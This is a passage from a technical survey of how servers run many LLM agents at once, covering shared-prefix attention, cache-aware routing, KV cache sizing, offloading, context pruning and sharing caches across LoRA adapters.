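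The arrangement in the last row needs a different attention kernel, the small program that computes attention on the chip. For each new token, attention gives every earlier token a positive weight and takes the weighted average of their values. *Hydragen* (2024) splits this calculation into one part for the shared prefix and another for the agent's private suffix. An exact rule combines the two:

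O = (Zp·Op + Zs·Os)/(Zp + Zs)

Here Op and Os are the weighted averages over the prefix and the suffix, and Zp and Zs are the sums of the weights in each part. Op uses the same keys and values for every agent, so the chip can load them once and apply them to every agent's token, as it does with the model's weights in a batch. It calculates Os separately for each agent. The result is the same as in ordinary attention, apart from rounding.

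Real traffic seldom has just one common prefix. In two of the traces that Yi and colleagues examined, a batch contained 2.7 different shared prefixes on average, some of them nested inside others. Their kernel, PAT, groups requests by prefix before each step and merges the partial results afterwards, which cut attention time by 53.5% on average. *GraniKV* (Jeon and Yoo, 2026) stores shared prefixes in contiguous memory, which a kernel can read more efficiently than scattered blocks. With a common prefix of 16,000 tokens, the system produced 2.16 times as much output as standard SGLang on a model with 8 billion weights, and 1.57 times as much on a model with 32 billion weights spread over four chips. It made almost no difference with short prefixes.

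The gain also depends on the model. Zhao and Flanigan reached a factor of 3.7 on an A100 chip with CodeLlama-7B, in which every attention head has its own keys and values. The factor was 1.3 to 1.9 on models whose heads share keys and values in groups, as is common in newer designs. These models have smaller caches, so reusing context saves less reading.

Shared-prefix attention also helps only agents that are generating text at the same time. An agent that returns to its own history can't share the work of reading it with other agents, and according to the AgentX figures, most reuse is of this kind. Shared-prefix attention is also less widely available than prefix caching. Jeon and Yoo had to add the necessary kernel to SGLang themselves because the official version had none. Hundreds of forks running on standard software may therefore slow each other down even when there is plenty of free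 memory.

### Sending agents back to their caches

A large service runs many copies of the model, each with its own cache. If a router ignores these caches when it spreads requests over N machines, the second turn of a session has about a 1 in N chance of reaching the machine that served the first (Dhanani and Kosec of NVIDIA, 2026, *Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo*). Dynamo, NVIDIA's program for coordinating such machines, keeps an index of the cache blocks that each one holds. For every request, it adds the work of computing each machine's missing blocks to that machine's current load, and picks the machine with the lowest total.

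Sending a session to a chip that doesn't hold its cached context can severely reduce performance. Quilici and colleagues ran 32 AgentX sessions with the model MiniMax M3 on four chips, each with its own quarter of the cache memory. Sessions often landed on the wrong chip, which then had to reprocess up to 300,000 tokens. The system reused 28.8% of the input when it could have reused 96.0%, so it processed about 18 times as many tokens as necessary.

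But a router that always sends requests to the machine with the best cache match leaves some machines overloaded and others idle. *DLB* (Balseiro, Wydrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google spreads requests for its Gemini models over many sites. When 68 services switched to a router that tracks each site's load almost continuously, their median response time fell by 17%. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) reports that cache reuse and load balancing conflicted throughout a year of traffic on a commercial platform, which covered 6.12 billion requests. For most of those requests, the cache held either nearly all of the input or nearly none, so sending a request to the wrong machine usually loses the whole benefit of the cache.

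For coding agents, sending each session back to the chip that holds its cache seems to work better than balancing load across chips. vLLM's developers tried balancing AgentX sessions by queue length, by running tokens and by cache use, and each method did worse than always returning a session to the same chip. Agents usually return within seconds, while their caches are still in place. A different chip can take over a session by fetching the session's cache from a shared store in slower memory, but the fetched blocks take up space that other sessions could have used.

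*CacheRoute* (2026) proposes assigning frequent prefixes to machines in advance. Its router measures how often each prefix occurs, distributes the frequent ones so that each machine's expected load is similar, and leaves the rest to an ordinary load balancer. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model, distributing prefixes this way lowered the imbalance between machines from 3.46 to 1.24. The system could then handle at least 500 requests a second within its latency target, up from 240.

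The conflict is milder for a large group of forks. If the router spread the hundred subagents over eight chips, each chip would need its own copy of the 100,000-token history. The eight chips would hold 49 gigabytes in total, about twice what one chip would need for all hundred subagents, but an eighth of the 399 gigabytes needed if each subagent had a separate cache.

### The same text in different places

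Prefix caching doesn't help when the shared text comes after each agent's private text. In social simulations and some agent teams, every agent writes a message each round, and a program then adds all the messages to the end of each agent's own history. The messages are the same for everyone, but they follow different text and start at different positions. In *TokenDance*, Bian, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that 250 requests from ten such sessions filled 99.3% of the cache memory on an A100, compared with 59.2% for 250 unrelated requests.

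Older methods such as CacheBlend reuse this text approximately. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its key, so a program can rotate a cached key to fit its new position, but no similar correction exists for the different text that now comes before it. CacheBlend therefore computes fresh keys in one layer, compares them with the rotated ones, and recomputes only the tokens whose keys differ a lot.

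TokenDance does this work once per round instead of once per agent. The application puts a special token between the parts of each prompt, so the server can recognise a message wherever it stands. It rotates and compares the keys of all the agents together, then stores one agent's cache in full and, for each of the others, only the blocks that differ. Bian and colleagues found that between 91% and 97% of the cache matched for any two agents in a round of eight. If a stored difference is R times smaller than a full cache, N agents need the space of

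1 + (N − 1)/R

full caches. R was 11.2 for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and 17.5 for one with 14 billion, so ten agents would fit into the space of 1.8 and 1.5 caches.

The system could run up to 2.7 times as many agents as vLLM with prefix caching while keeping each round under 1.5 seconds. Its prefill was up to 1.9 times as fast as CacheBlend's. But Bian and colleagues tested capacity with at most ten agents on one chip. The savings also depend on shared messages making up most of each prompt. For coding agents with long private histories, the system would have to store much larger differences.

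This kind of reuse can also change what the agents write. In three of eight simulated scenarios, TokenDance produced exactly the same text as vLLM when both always chose the most likely token. In the other five, the outputs diverged at some point, and the numbers of rounds completed before that differed by 3.3% to 11.9%. Bian and colleagues attribute this to CacheBlend's approximation, because their additions to it don't change its results. They measured only agreement between the two systems, so it is unclear whether the altered replies were worse.

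### What defeats reuse

A subagent with a fresh context can reuse only the standard instructions and tool definitions, and only if its machine already has them cached. Dhanani and Kosec report that a team of four Claude Opus agents read 97.2% of its input from the cache. The same article also gives averages of 79.4% for such teammates and 91.3% for the short-lived subagents that a lead agent uses to explore. Dhanani and Kosec attribute the gap between these averages to each teammate's first call, which had to fill an empty cache. They don't explain how 79.4% fits with 97.2%. Perhaps the higher figure counts all tokens together, while the average weights every session equally, so short sessions that start with an empty cache lower it more.

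A subagent that writes a lot may well take less hardware time if it starts with a fresh context than if it forks an existing one. On Kimi K2.5, a subagent with a new 10,000-token briefing needs a prefill that a fork would avoid, but it then reads only 0.4 gigabytes of cache per step. A fork of the 100,000-token history reads 3.8 gigabytes per step unless the server has shared-prefix attention.

Editing the history invalidates the cache from the first changed token onwards. Many reasoning models write long chains of thought, which Dhanani and Kosec estimate make up about 40% of all generated tokens. If the harness later removes them, the model has to prefill all the text after them again. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes a way to move the surviving cache entries to their new positions instead. The moved entries don't enter the shared tree, so only that session can use them.

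In compaction, the harness replaces an agent's history with a summary when the agent reaches its context limit, for example 40,000 tokens in place of 175,000. The server can keep the opening instructions in cache but has to process the summary as new input. It does this once per compaction, and every later step reads less than a quarter as much cache as before.

Evicting an agent's cache does the most damage when the agent is about to resume, for instance after a tool call. Servers usually delete the least recently used blocks, so a burst of new subagents can push out the cache of the agent that started them. Dynamo lets the harness mark some requests as more important, and some serving programs then delete the other requests' blocks first. A better general rule is hard to find. In simulations by Nixon and colleagues, sophisticated policies from web and storage systems often did worse than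 deleting the oldest or least recently used entries.

In some newer models, some layers keep only a short window of recent tokens or a running summary, so the server can resume from a prefix only if it has a snapshot of that state from exactly where the prefix ends. AMD's serving program ATOM used to discard these snapshots, and on an AgentX trace it reused only 5.6% of the input, although it still held most of the matching text. After a correction it reused 96.45%, according to Quilici and colleagues. Snapshots take up memory, so vLLM saves one only at the end of each prompt and when a prefix appears for the second time. If several agents branch off in the middle of a turn, the second still has to recompute the missing state, which the third and later agents can reuse.

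## Keeping many long-running agents in memory

Once agents share the weights and any common prefix, most of the remaining memory goes to the KV cache of each agent's own history. Hong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contexture*, measured how cache space limits a server's throughput by replaying recorded agent sessions from a benchmark of command-line tasks on one Nvidia H200 chip, using a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. With room for 1.5 million cached tokens, the server finished at most 0.59 sessions a minute. Cutting the space to 1.0 million and then 0.76 million tokens lowered the maximum to 0.45 and 0.35, although the chip's speed was unchanged. To run more agents on the same chip, an operator has to shrink each cache or keep some caches elsewhere while their agents wait.

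### The size of one cache

In standard attention, an agent's cache takes up this many bytes:

2 × L × H × D × b × n

- L is the number of layers.
- H is the number of KV heads, the separate sets of keys and values that a layer stores for each token.
- D is the head size, the count of numbers in one key or value.
- b is the number of bytes per number.
- n is the number of tokens in the context.

The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*, applied the formula to Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 48 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 256. At two bytes per number, each token takes 393,216 bytes, so a context of 4,096 tokens takes 1.6 gigabytes. On a MacBook with 10.2 gigabytes left for caches, this many agents fit:

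| Context of each agent | Agents at 16 bits per number | Agents at 4 bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 6 | 24 |
| 8,192 tokens | 3 | 12 |
| 16,384 tokens | 1 | 6 |
| 32,768 tokens | 0 | 3 |

### Ways to shrink the cache

Model designers and operators have found ways to reduce almost every factor in the formula, and each carries some risk to accuracy:

| Method | Effect on the cache | Risk |
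|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Several query heads share one KV head, so H falls | The shared keys and values hold less varied information |
| Latent attention | A compact summary replaces the separate keys and values | The summary may lose detail |
| Sliding-window attention | In some layers, n stops growing at the window length | Those layers can't look up older tokens |
| Sparse attention | The chip reads only selected tokens, but usually still stores them all | The selection may miss a token that matters |
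| Linear attention | A state of fixed size replaces the growing cache in some layers | Exact details of a long history may fade |
| Lower precision | b falls | Rounding errors |

All of these except lower precision are normally part of the model's design. An operator can't switch them on later, and the model's published test scores already include their effect. The operator usually chooses the precision, so the operator has to test its effect.

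Gemma's 16 query heads share 8 KV heads, which halves its cache. Latent attention can save more. Qwen2.5-72B needs almost nine times as much cache per token as Kimi K2.5. The Qwen figure is calculated at two bytes per number and the Kimi figure at one, which explains a factor of two. The models' designs account for the remaining factor of about four.

The serving software also has to use the model's memory-saving design. Forty of Gemma's 48 layers use only the last 1,024 tokens, but Shkolnikov's figures assume that all 48 store the full context. A program that stored only those 1,024 tokens in the 40 layers would need about a fifth of the space at 32,768 tokens, and four such agents would fit at 16 bits instead of none. LMCache, a program that stores KV caches outside the chip, made a similar change for DeepSeek-V4. Quilici and colleagues report that the change cut storage per token almost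 twentyfold.

With linear attention, the server also has to keep snapshots of the model's state. In *Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that vLLM sometimes deleted a snapshot but kept the ordinary cache blocks that depended on it. These blocks, useless without the snapshot, made up as much as 38% of the cached attention data that matched new requests. On one trace of agents with subagents, vLLM recomputed 46.2% of all input tokens. Keeping each running agent's latest snapshot together with its blocks lowered that share to 29.1%.

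Shkolnikov's 4-bit format also stores a scale and an offset for every 64 numbers, so it takes 28% of the 16-bit size. He measured its effect on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity rose by 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.0% for a small DeepSeek coding model, while Gemma's fell by 0.7%, which is within measurement noise. But because perplexity is an average over many tokens, it could hide an occasional error in a file name or number that an agent needs to copy exactly.

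### How long agents wait

While an agent waits for a tool, it doesn't need the chip, but its cache still occupies memory. Most tool calls are short. In the Codex sessions that Qiao and colleagues analysed, the median pause was 5.2 seconds, slightly longer than in AgentX, and one pause in a hundred lasted more than 81 seconds. Some kinds of work involve much longer waits. In *IdleSpec* (2026), agents on MLE-Bench, a benchmark in which they train machine-learning models, spent more than 12.5 times as long on tools as on reasoning.

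Agents spend even longer waiting for people. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. Nearly all had more than one message from the developer, and the median session among these spent 80.1% of its time waiting for the developer, 13.7% on the model and 2.0% on tools. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* reports a similar pattern in 35,037 other sessions. The median session was active for 20% of its lifetime, and 70% of sessions were active for less than half of theirs.

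These figures describe sessions, so they don't show that AI chips idle for more than half the time between agent steps, as people sometimes claim. A chip that serves many sessions can be busy all the time even if each session mostly waits. The evidence about the chips themselves is mixed. According to Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026), researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin found some chips saturated and others idle. Their proposed system puts more agents on each chip and loads the next agent's state before the chip needs it. They report that consolidating work this way freed about a third of the chips.

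### Reloading or recomputing

While an agent waits, the server can leave the agent's cache in HBM, move it to ordinary memory or disk, or delete it and recompute it later. Recomputing the cache takes a lot of compute when the agent's history is long.

Reloading is faster than recomputing if

t₀ + kn/R < n/p

where t₀ is the fixed delay of a transfer, k the size of the cache per token, n the number of tokens, R the transfer speed, and p the number of input tokens the chip can process per second. For long contexts t₀ hardly matters, and n cancels out. Reloading then wins whenever R is greater than kp. Shkolnikov puts p at 10,000 or more for data-centre chips. At 10,000, the break-even speed is 0.38 gigabytes a second for Kimi K2.5 and 3.3 for Qwen2.5-72B. A current connection between a graphics chip and ordinary memory carries up to 64 gigabytes a second, so reloading should win easily unless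 many agents return at once and have to share the connection.

Quilici and colleagues report that AMD's ATOM took 0.32 seconds to reload 32,000 tokens from ordinary memory and about 2.5 seconds to recompute them. The difference is larger on slow hardware. Shkolnikov's laptop processes only about 260 tokens a second with Gemma. It took 172 seconds to recompute a context of 32,768 tokens, but when it could load the 4-bit cache from disk, it began replying 1.8 seconds after a request. Reloading also leaves the chip's arithmetic units free for other agents.

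### Deciding which caches to keep

HBM is still the best place for the cache of an agent that will return in a few seconds, but the server has to guess which agents will. *UNISON* (He, Li and Zeng, 2026) criticizes the usual least-recently-used rule for treating an agent in the middle of a tool call like an abandoned conversation, even though the agent is almost certain to come back. In Zhang and colleagues' traces from five benchmarks, the share of input found in the cache was about 44 percentage points lower under this rule than it would have been with unlimited memory.

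A server can also keep each cache for a limited time. This seems to happen with Copilot's sessions. Liu and colleagues found that when the developer replied within 2 minutes, the median request still had at least 95% of its input in the cache. After 2 to 10 minutes the median was about 70%, and after longer pauses it was 5% or less.

*Continuum* (2025) limits how long a cache is kept during each tool call, weighing the benefit of reuse against the drawback of blocking memory. It also schedules whole agent tasks in order of arrival, so a task that started early doesn't rejoin the back of the queue after every tool call. *Continuum* reports that tasks finished sooner across several models and types of hardware. Hong and colleagues saw much less benefit when they ran the published program with its default settings, as throughput stayed within 6% of a server without it in all eight configurations.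 By default, the program keeps a cache for two seconds if the tool's average running time is shorter than that. More than half of the pauses in AgentX last longer than two seconds, so this limit would often expire too early.

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict when each agent will return. They first tested a rule that was given every agent's return time in advance. With a small cache, 52.3% of the input was in the cache under this rule, compared with 42.4% under the least-recently-used rule. With a cache twice as large, the least-recently-used rule did slightly better, at 74.9% against 74.3%. Their system, CacheScout, learns to predict which agent will run next from an agent's role and recent actions. It raised the share of input found in the chip's cache by up to 38 percentage points, but throughput by at most 15%.

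Prediction by role is less useful for a hundred copies of the same agent, so He and colleagues rank sessions by the average length of their past waits and by how likely they are to end at their current step. They designed a small circuit, placed next to the memory, to do this ranking. On 1,415 recorded sessions, their method found more of the input in the cache than the other practical rules they tested, though the gain ranged from 0.3% to 23.1%.

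### More HBM, with ordinary memory behind it

Quilici and colleagues' AgentX results show how extra HBM and ordinary memory work together. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on servers with eight B200 or eight B300 chips. The B300 has 50% more HBM.

| | B300 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent sessions | 384 | 196 |
| Cached tokens in HBM | about 43 million | about 22 million |
| Input found in HBM | 91% | 73% |
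| Further input found in ordinary memory | 1.36% | nearly 20% |

The B300s had 50% more memory than the B200s but room for almost twice as many cached tokens, because the weights take the same space on both servers. For example, if the weights and other fixed data fill 48% of the B200s' memory, 52% is left for caches. The B300s would have space for caches equal to 102% of the B200s' total memory.

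Both servers had room for about 112,000 tokens per session, so space per session doesn't explain why the B200s had less of the input cached in HBM. Perhaps a few very long sessions can displace a larger share of a smaller cache. The B200s spent more time on transfers, but both servers had 92% to 93% of the input cached at some level, so the B200s didn't have to recompute much more. Relative to hardware cost, the two servers performed similarly.

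The server usually writes each new block to both HBM and ordinary memory, so it can free HBM immediately when an agent pauses, without a transfer. Because ordinary memory then duplicates everything in HBM, it adds little capacity unless it is considerably larger than the HBM cache. Quilici and colleagues recommend making it 1.5 to 3 times as large. They report that vLLM running DeepSeek-V4 produced 81.7% more output when it offloaded caches than when it recomputed whatever no longer fitted in HBM.

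### Spreading caches over servers and chips

A server can also use the memory of other servers. Mooncake, an open-source program, combines part of each server's ordinary memory or disk into one pool. A central index records where each cache block is, so a server that lacks a block can copy it over the network. Qiao and colleagues tested Mooncake with Kimi K2.5 on twelve GB200 chips. The share of input found in the cache rose from 1.7% to 92.2%, and throughput rose to 3.8 times its original level. The original system reused only the standard instructions, so a server that already kept most sessions' histories would gain less.

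In their second test, they deliberately sent requests to the servers in rotation, so agents often reached a server that didn't hold their cache. As they scaled from 75 sessions on 12 chips to 375 sessions on 60, servers still found more than 95% of the input in the pool, and throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of chips. With a pool like this, an agent can resume on any server that has capacity.

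Operators can also split a single context's cache across chips. When several chips run one model, each usually takes some of the attention heads. If there are more chips than KV heads, some chips hold the same keys and values. Decode context parallelism removes these duplicates by giving each chip a different stretch of the context. Each chip computes attention over its own stretch, and the software merges the results into exactly what one chip would have computed over the whole context. The possible saving depends on how many duplicates the model would create. MiniMax M3 has four KV heads, so eight chips would hold two copies of each head's cache, and splitting can save at most a factor of two. In latent attention, all heads use the same summary, so eight chips could hold eight copies without splitting.

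### When the memory is full

Once running agents fill the HBM, vLLM interrupts some requests, deletes their caches and recomputes them later. In Hong and colleagues' test, the memory first filled up at 0.56 sessions a minute, just below the maximum of 0.59. At higher loads, the server interrupted requests up to 140 times per run, throughput levelled off and agents waited longer. Recomputation also slows agents that have kept their caches. Recomputing 8,000 tokens a second alongside them cut their combined output by 42% to 48%. Slower agents occupy memory for longer, which can cause further interruptions.

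A server can even stop entirely. In one LMCache test with 32 concurrent sessions, each request reserved space for its whole context of more than 100,000 tokens before loading any of it. After 28 requests had completed, the waiting requests together held all the memory, but none had enough to start. When the program reserved space piece by piece instead, the test completed 120 requests.

An operator can prevent some of this by limiting how many agents are active at once. NVIDIA describes a scheduler for Dynamo that manages each agent's whole run and can pause and resume it at tool calls. The operator can then keep more agents in progress than fit in HBM, though each takes longer to finish.

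### Removing old context while an agent runs

Harnesses usually shorten long histories by compaction, which replaces them with summaries. Liu and colleagues found compaction in only 7.8% of Copilot sessions, but those sessions used 44% of all tokens. The harness has no information about how full the server's memory is, so compaction may start too late. In one of Hong and colleagues' runs, the memory was at least 95% full for 20 minutes before any session was long enough to trigger compaction. Writing a summary also delayed the agent by a median of 91 seconds.

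Contexture, the system built by Hong and colleagues, removes outdated text on the server without using a model to select it. When an agent rereads a file, Contexture marks the earlier copy as a candidate for removal. It marks a failed test result only when the same test later passes. These rules marked 64% of the tokens in the agents' final histories. The system waits two more steps before removing any marked text, in case the agent still needs it.

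Like any edit to the history, such a removal also discards the cached work after that point. In one example, cutting 2,000 tokens from a 64,000-token context forced the server to reprocess 41,000 tokens. Contexture therefore removes text immediately only if the server has already lost that part of the cache. Otherwise it waits until running requests hold more than 80% of the cache memory, and then removes the text only if doing so invalidates at most six cached tokens for each token removed.

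Hong and colleagues compared systems by how many sessions per minute they could finish before the slowest tenth took more than ten times as long as on an empty server. Contexture finished 20% to 73% more than the best of four alternatives: keeping the full history, compaction, Continuum, and a method in which a model edits the history. A cruder method, which hides all but the ten latest tool results, was faster in three of the eight configurations, but its task success there fell by 9 to 28 percentage points. With Contexture, success was 1.4 points higher on average than with full histories and at worst 3.7 points lower. They measured success only on tasks that agents had solved at least once before, so these results are little evidence about harder ones.

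The throughput figures come from replayed sessions, in which the agents can't react to the missing text. When live agents ran one of the configurations, throughput was 13% higher than with full histories, compared with 24% in the replay. Contexture also raised throughput by 23% on an H100 when the server could offload caches to ordinary memory, because an agent still needs its whole context in HBM while it is writing.

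The harness keeps the full history, but the model receives only the shortened version. A monitor that reads the harness's log may therefore see a warning or test result that was no longer in the agent's context when the agent acted. To find out what the agent could see then, a reviewer would also need the server's record of what the server had removed.

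## Different agents from one set of base weights

Agents can share weights, batches and caches most easily when they all run exactly the same model. But operators often want agents that behave differently, such as one that writes code and another that reviews it. They can give each role its own instructions or change the weights slightly for each role.

### A different prompt for each role

Giving agents different prompts takes fewer computing resources than any other way of making them differ. The weights stay the same, so all the agents can share a batch, and each role adds only the tokens that describe it. If that description comes after the agents' shared history, they can also use one cache for that history.

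Small models may need extra trained weights, not just a prompt, to do a task well. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on questions about 8,000 tokens of text. The model scored 43.3 out of 100 unmodified and 72.5 with extra weights trained for the task.

### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, which produces a new model that needs its own memory and its own batch. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the base weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with

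W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank. Together, B and A contain r(d + k) numbers, compared with dk in W. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%.

An adapter is a set of such pairs for many of the model's matrices. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 7,051 public adapters for seven base models. The median rank was 16, and three quarters of the adapters changed all seven of the main matrices in a layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-16 adapter that changes all seven has 42 million numbers and takes 84 megabytes at two bytes each. The base model takes 16 gigabytes, about 190 times as much. A hundred such adapters need 8.4 gigabytes, while a hundred fine-tuned copies of the model would need 1.6 terabytes. Adapters are smaller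 relative to the base model when the model is larger. Wang, Ren and Gui (2026), in *ForkKV*, give the size of a rank-16 adapter for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 as about 400 megabytes, or 0.28% of the model.

### Many adapters in one batch

An operator can calculate W + BA in advance and store the result. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but that copy of the weights then serves only one role. To serve several roles from one copy, the server keeps the parts separate and calculates

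Wx + B(Ax)

where x is the model's intermediate result for a token. It can compute Wx for the whole batch with one reading of W. The second term needs a different A and B for each role, and computing it for one role after another would leave the chip idle much of the time.

Two systems from 2023 solved most of this problem. Punica introduced a kernel that fetches the right pair of matrices for each request and processes requests with different adapters together. S-LoRA kept all the adapters in ordinary memory and copied the active ones into a pool in HBM that also held the KV caches. Both code repositories are now archived, but current software uses the same methods. vLLM's source code credits Punica for its adapter kernels, and SGLang's documentation credits both systems. Operators can load and remove adapters while vLLM or SGLang is running, up to a set limit. Kliukovkin notes that llama.cpp,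 which is popular for running models on personal computers, also lets each request specify an adapter but doesn't batch requests that use different ones.

The extra arithmetic is small, but the chip has to read every adapter in use at each decode step. If a hundred agents on Llama 3.1 8B each use a different 84-megabyte adapter, this adds 8.4 gigabytes to the 16 gigabytes of base weights, compared with 84 megabytes if they all share one. These reads matter less when agents have long histories, because each adapter is only as large as this model's KV cache for 640 tokens. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens reads 13 gigabytes of cache per step.

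The chip also processes small matrices inefficiently. In Rajput's test, processing 8,192 tokens took 413 milliseconds without an adapter and 489 with one, an increase of 18%, although the adapter added far less than that to the arithmetic. Those times come from general research software, so a program built for serving may do better.

A few adapters may get most of the requests. Kliukovkin cites a production service with more than a thousand adapters for one model in one region, where the five most popular received over 70% of the requests. The server can keep the popular adapters in HBM and load the others as requests arrive for them. Copying 84 megabytes from ordinary memory at 64 gigabytes a second takes just over a millisecond.

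It is hard to tell from published results how much newer systems improve on this. Of the 62 systems that Kliukovkin reviewed, 27 were compared with "vLLM", but that name referred to at least five different set-ups. One system reported up to 57.9 times the throughput of vLLM with merged weights, while another gained only 5% to 9% over vLLM's own adapter support with 32 adapters. The median main experiment used 20 adapters, and only ten papers tested 1,000 or more, often by duplicating a few adapters or using adapters filled with random numbers.

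A small adapter file can change how an agent behaves, so a safety test of the base model doesn't show how the model behaves with each adapter. MinT, one of the 62 systems in the review, has a catalogue of a million adapter versions, though its serving tests kept only 64 of them ready for use. None of the 62 systems deals with whether to admit an untrusted adapter.

### Why adapters break cache sharing

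Two agents with different adapters can't share a KV cache for the same text without introducing errors. Most adapters change the matrices that produce keys and values, so the caches differ from the first layer onwards. An adapter that changes only other matrices still alters the first layer's output, and therefore the keys and values in every later layer.

Separate caches can take up far more memory than the adapters. Wang and colleagues give the example of 16 agents on Llama 3 8B with the same 32,000-token context. Each agent needs 4 gigabytes of cache, so the total is 64 gigabytes instead of the 4 that a shared cache would need. When the researchers increased the number of concurrent workflows from one to eight, each with its own adapters, throughput fell by about 90%.

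One response is to ignore the difference. Rajput had the base model process the shared text, then gave its cache to agents with ordinary adapters. With 8,000 tokens of context, the first token arrived after 30 milliseconds instead of 486, not counting the one-time 417 milliseconds needed to build the cache. Scores on questions about a text fell by 6.6 points when the text was 2,000 tokens long and by 4.5 points when it was 8,000 tokens long. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores fell by 4.6 points with one adapter but by 0.8 points after Rajput retrained it from a different random start. The program also copied the cache for each agent, so sharing saved time but no storage.

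The loss can be much larger. When Wang and colleagues shared a whole cache between adapters, Llama 3 8B's score on a tool-calling test fell from 39.8 to 17.8. In their five other combinations of model and test, the drop was at most 3.6 points. An operator would have to test whether each adapter tolerates this kind of sharing.

### Sharing most of the cache

ForkKV, the system built by Wang and colleagues, splits each key and value into the two terms of the LoRA formula. It stores Wx once for all agents and keeps only Ax for each of them. In Llama 3 8B, Wx has 1,024 numbers per layer for the keys and as many for the values, while Ax has only 16 for each. An agent's private part is therefore 64 times smaller than a full cache. For N agents, the memory needed as a fraction of N full caches is

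1/N + r/n

where r is the rank, here 16, and n is 1,024. A special attention kernel rebuilds the keys inside the chip, so the full version never takes up space in HBM. For the values, it first takes the weighted average of the small Ax parts and multiplies by B only once at the end, which gives the same result with less work.

ForkKV's main claim is that 8 gigabytes of cache can hold 32 times as many agents as it can with ordinary caching. With a 32,000-token context, ordinary caching fits two agents at 4 gigabytes each. ForkKV needs 4 gigabytes for the shared part and 64 megabytes for each agent, so it fits 64. The factor depends on memory size and would be 48 with 16 gigabytes. The calculation leaves out text that belongs to only one agent. If each agent had 5,000 tokens of its own, which take about 0.6 gigabytes, 8 gigabytes would fit five agents with ForkKV and one with ordinary caching.

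In tests with running agents, ForkKV reduced the average memory per agent by a factor of 12.7 and finished 1.25 to 3.04 times as many tasks per second as standard software. With only four workflows of one type, it was slower than standard software, because the full caches fit in memory and ForkKV took extra time to rebuild the keys.

The split is exact only in the first layer, where x is the same for every agent. After that, each adapter has changed x, so Wx should differ too, but ForkKV shares one version among all agents. The inputs stayed very similar, with a cosine similarity above 99.4% (100% means they point in exactly the same direction). Across three models and two benchmarks, scores fell by 0.71 points on average and by 1.60 at most.

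*LRAgent* (Jeon, Ha and Kim, 2026) uses the same split for teams of three agents that plan, act and review. Its adapters change only the queries and values, and the agents' keys turned out to be so similar that the agents share them completely. One version, BaseShared, keeps a private Ax for each agent and works with ordinary adapters. It saves memory but not much computation, because each agent still has to run the shared text through the model to calculate its own Ax. ForkKV should have the same limitation. The other version, BaseLRShared, requires adapters trained with a common A, so that only B differs between roles. The agents can then share Ax as well, and each processes only text that no other agent has read. Throughput rose by a factor of up to 1.42 with BaseShared and up to 2.46 with BaseLRShared.

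In LRAgent, the agent that reads a text first creates the shared part of the cache for the others. An agent's answer can therefore depend slightly on the order in which the agents ran, which may make a decision harder to reproduce. *LiveLoRA* (2026) keeps A fixed for a different purpose, which is to let an agent keep its cache when the operator updates its adapter during a session. A reviewer investigating such a session would need to know which adapter version wrote each part of it.

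### Training agents to use a common cache

*PrefillShare* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the unmodified base model to do the prefill for every role, including text that other agents have written. Each role has its own decoder, a version of the model trained to continue from the base model's cache. On mathematics, coding and tool use, the decoders scored within one point of ordinary fully fine-tuned models. Without this training, accuracy collapsed as models took more of their cache from the base model.

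However, a fully trained decoder is a complete set of weights, so PrefillShare gives up one of the main savings. In the main serving test, four roles needed four chips for decoding, and agents with different roles couldn't share a decoding batch. Woo and colleagues also trained decoders with LoRA. These decoders came within 0.2 points of ordinary LoRA on a mathematics test and could avoid the extra copies of the weights.

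The system had up to twice the throughput of separate models, and its 95th-percentile response time was up to 4.5 times shorter. Some of the gain comes from letting any prefill machine serve any role. In a test where the agents shared only 0.2% of their prompts, the 95th-percentile response time still fell by 62% at one of the higher loads.

| Method | Shared between roles | Separate for each role | Training needed | Largest reported loss |
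|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForkKV | Wx for keys and values | Ax and B | None beyond ordinary adapters | 1.6 points |
| LRAgent, BaseShared | Keys, and Wx for values | Ax and B for values | None beyond ordinary adapters | 0.7 points |
| LRAgent, BaseLRShared | Keys, and Wx and Ax for values | B for values | Adapters with a common A | 1.4 points |
| PrefillShare | Prefill and the whole input cache | Decoder weights | A special decoder for each role | 0.9 points |

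The losses come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. PrefillShare's loss is measured against full fine-tuning, and the others against the same adapters with separate caches. Jeon and colleagues tested both versions of LRAgent with adapters that shared the same A matrix.

*Activated LoRA* (2025) avoids the approximation with adapters that take effect only from a chosen point in the text. Text before that point keeps the base model's keys and values, so the adapter can reuse the existing cache unchanged. For example, an adapter trained to check answers can start as soon as the base model finishes writing, without reprocessing the conversation. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) added this to vLLM, where the base model can also reuse cache blocks that the adapter created. The adapters must be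 trained in this form from the start.

These methods have hardly reached production software. In November 2026, Kliukovkin found that the main serving programs had adopted the early techniques for batching and storing adapters, but not the cache formats that need retraining. Activated LoRA was a partial exception, supported by a training library and a modified version of vLLM. With standard software, a hundred agents with different adapters still need a hundred caches for the same history. An operator who wants many agents to share one long history therefore has a strong reason to give them identical weights and vary only their prompts.

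### Mixing several inputs together

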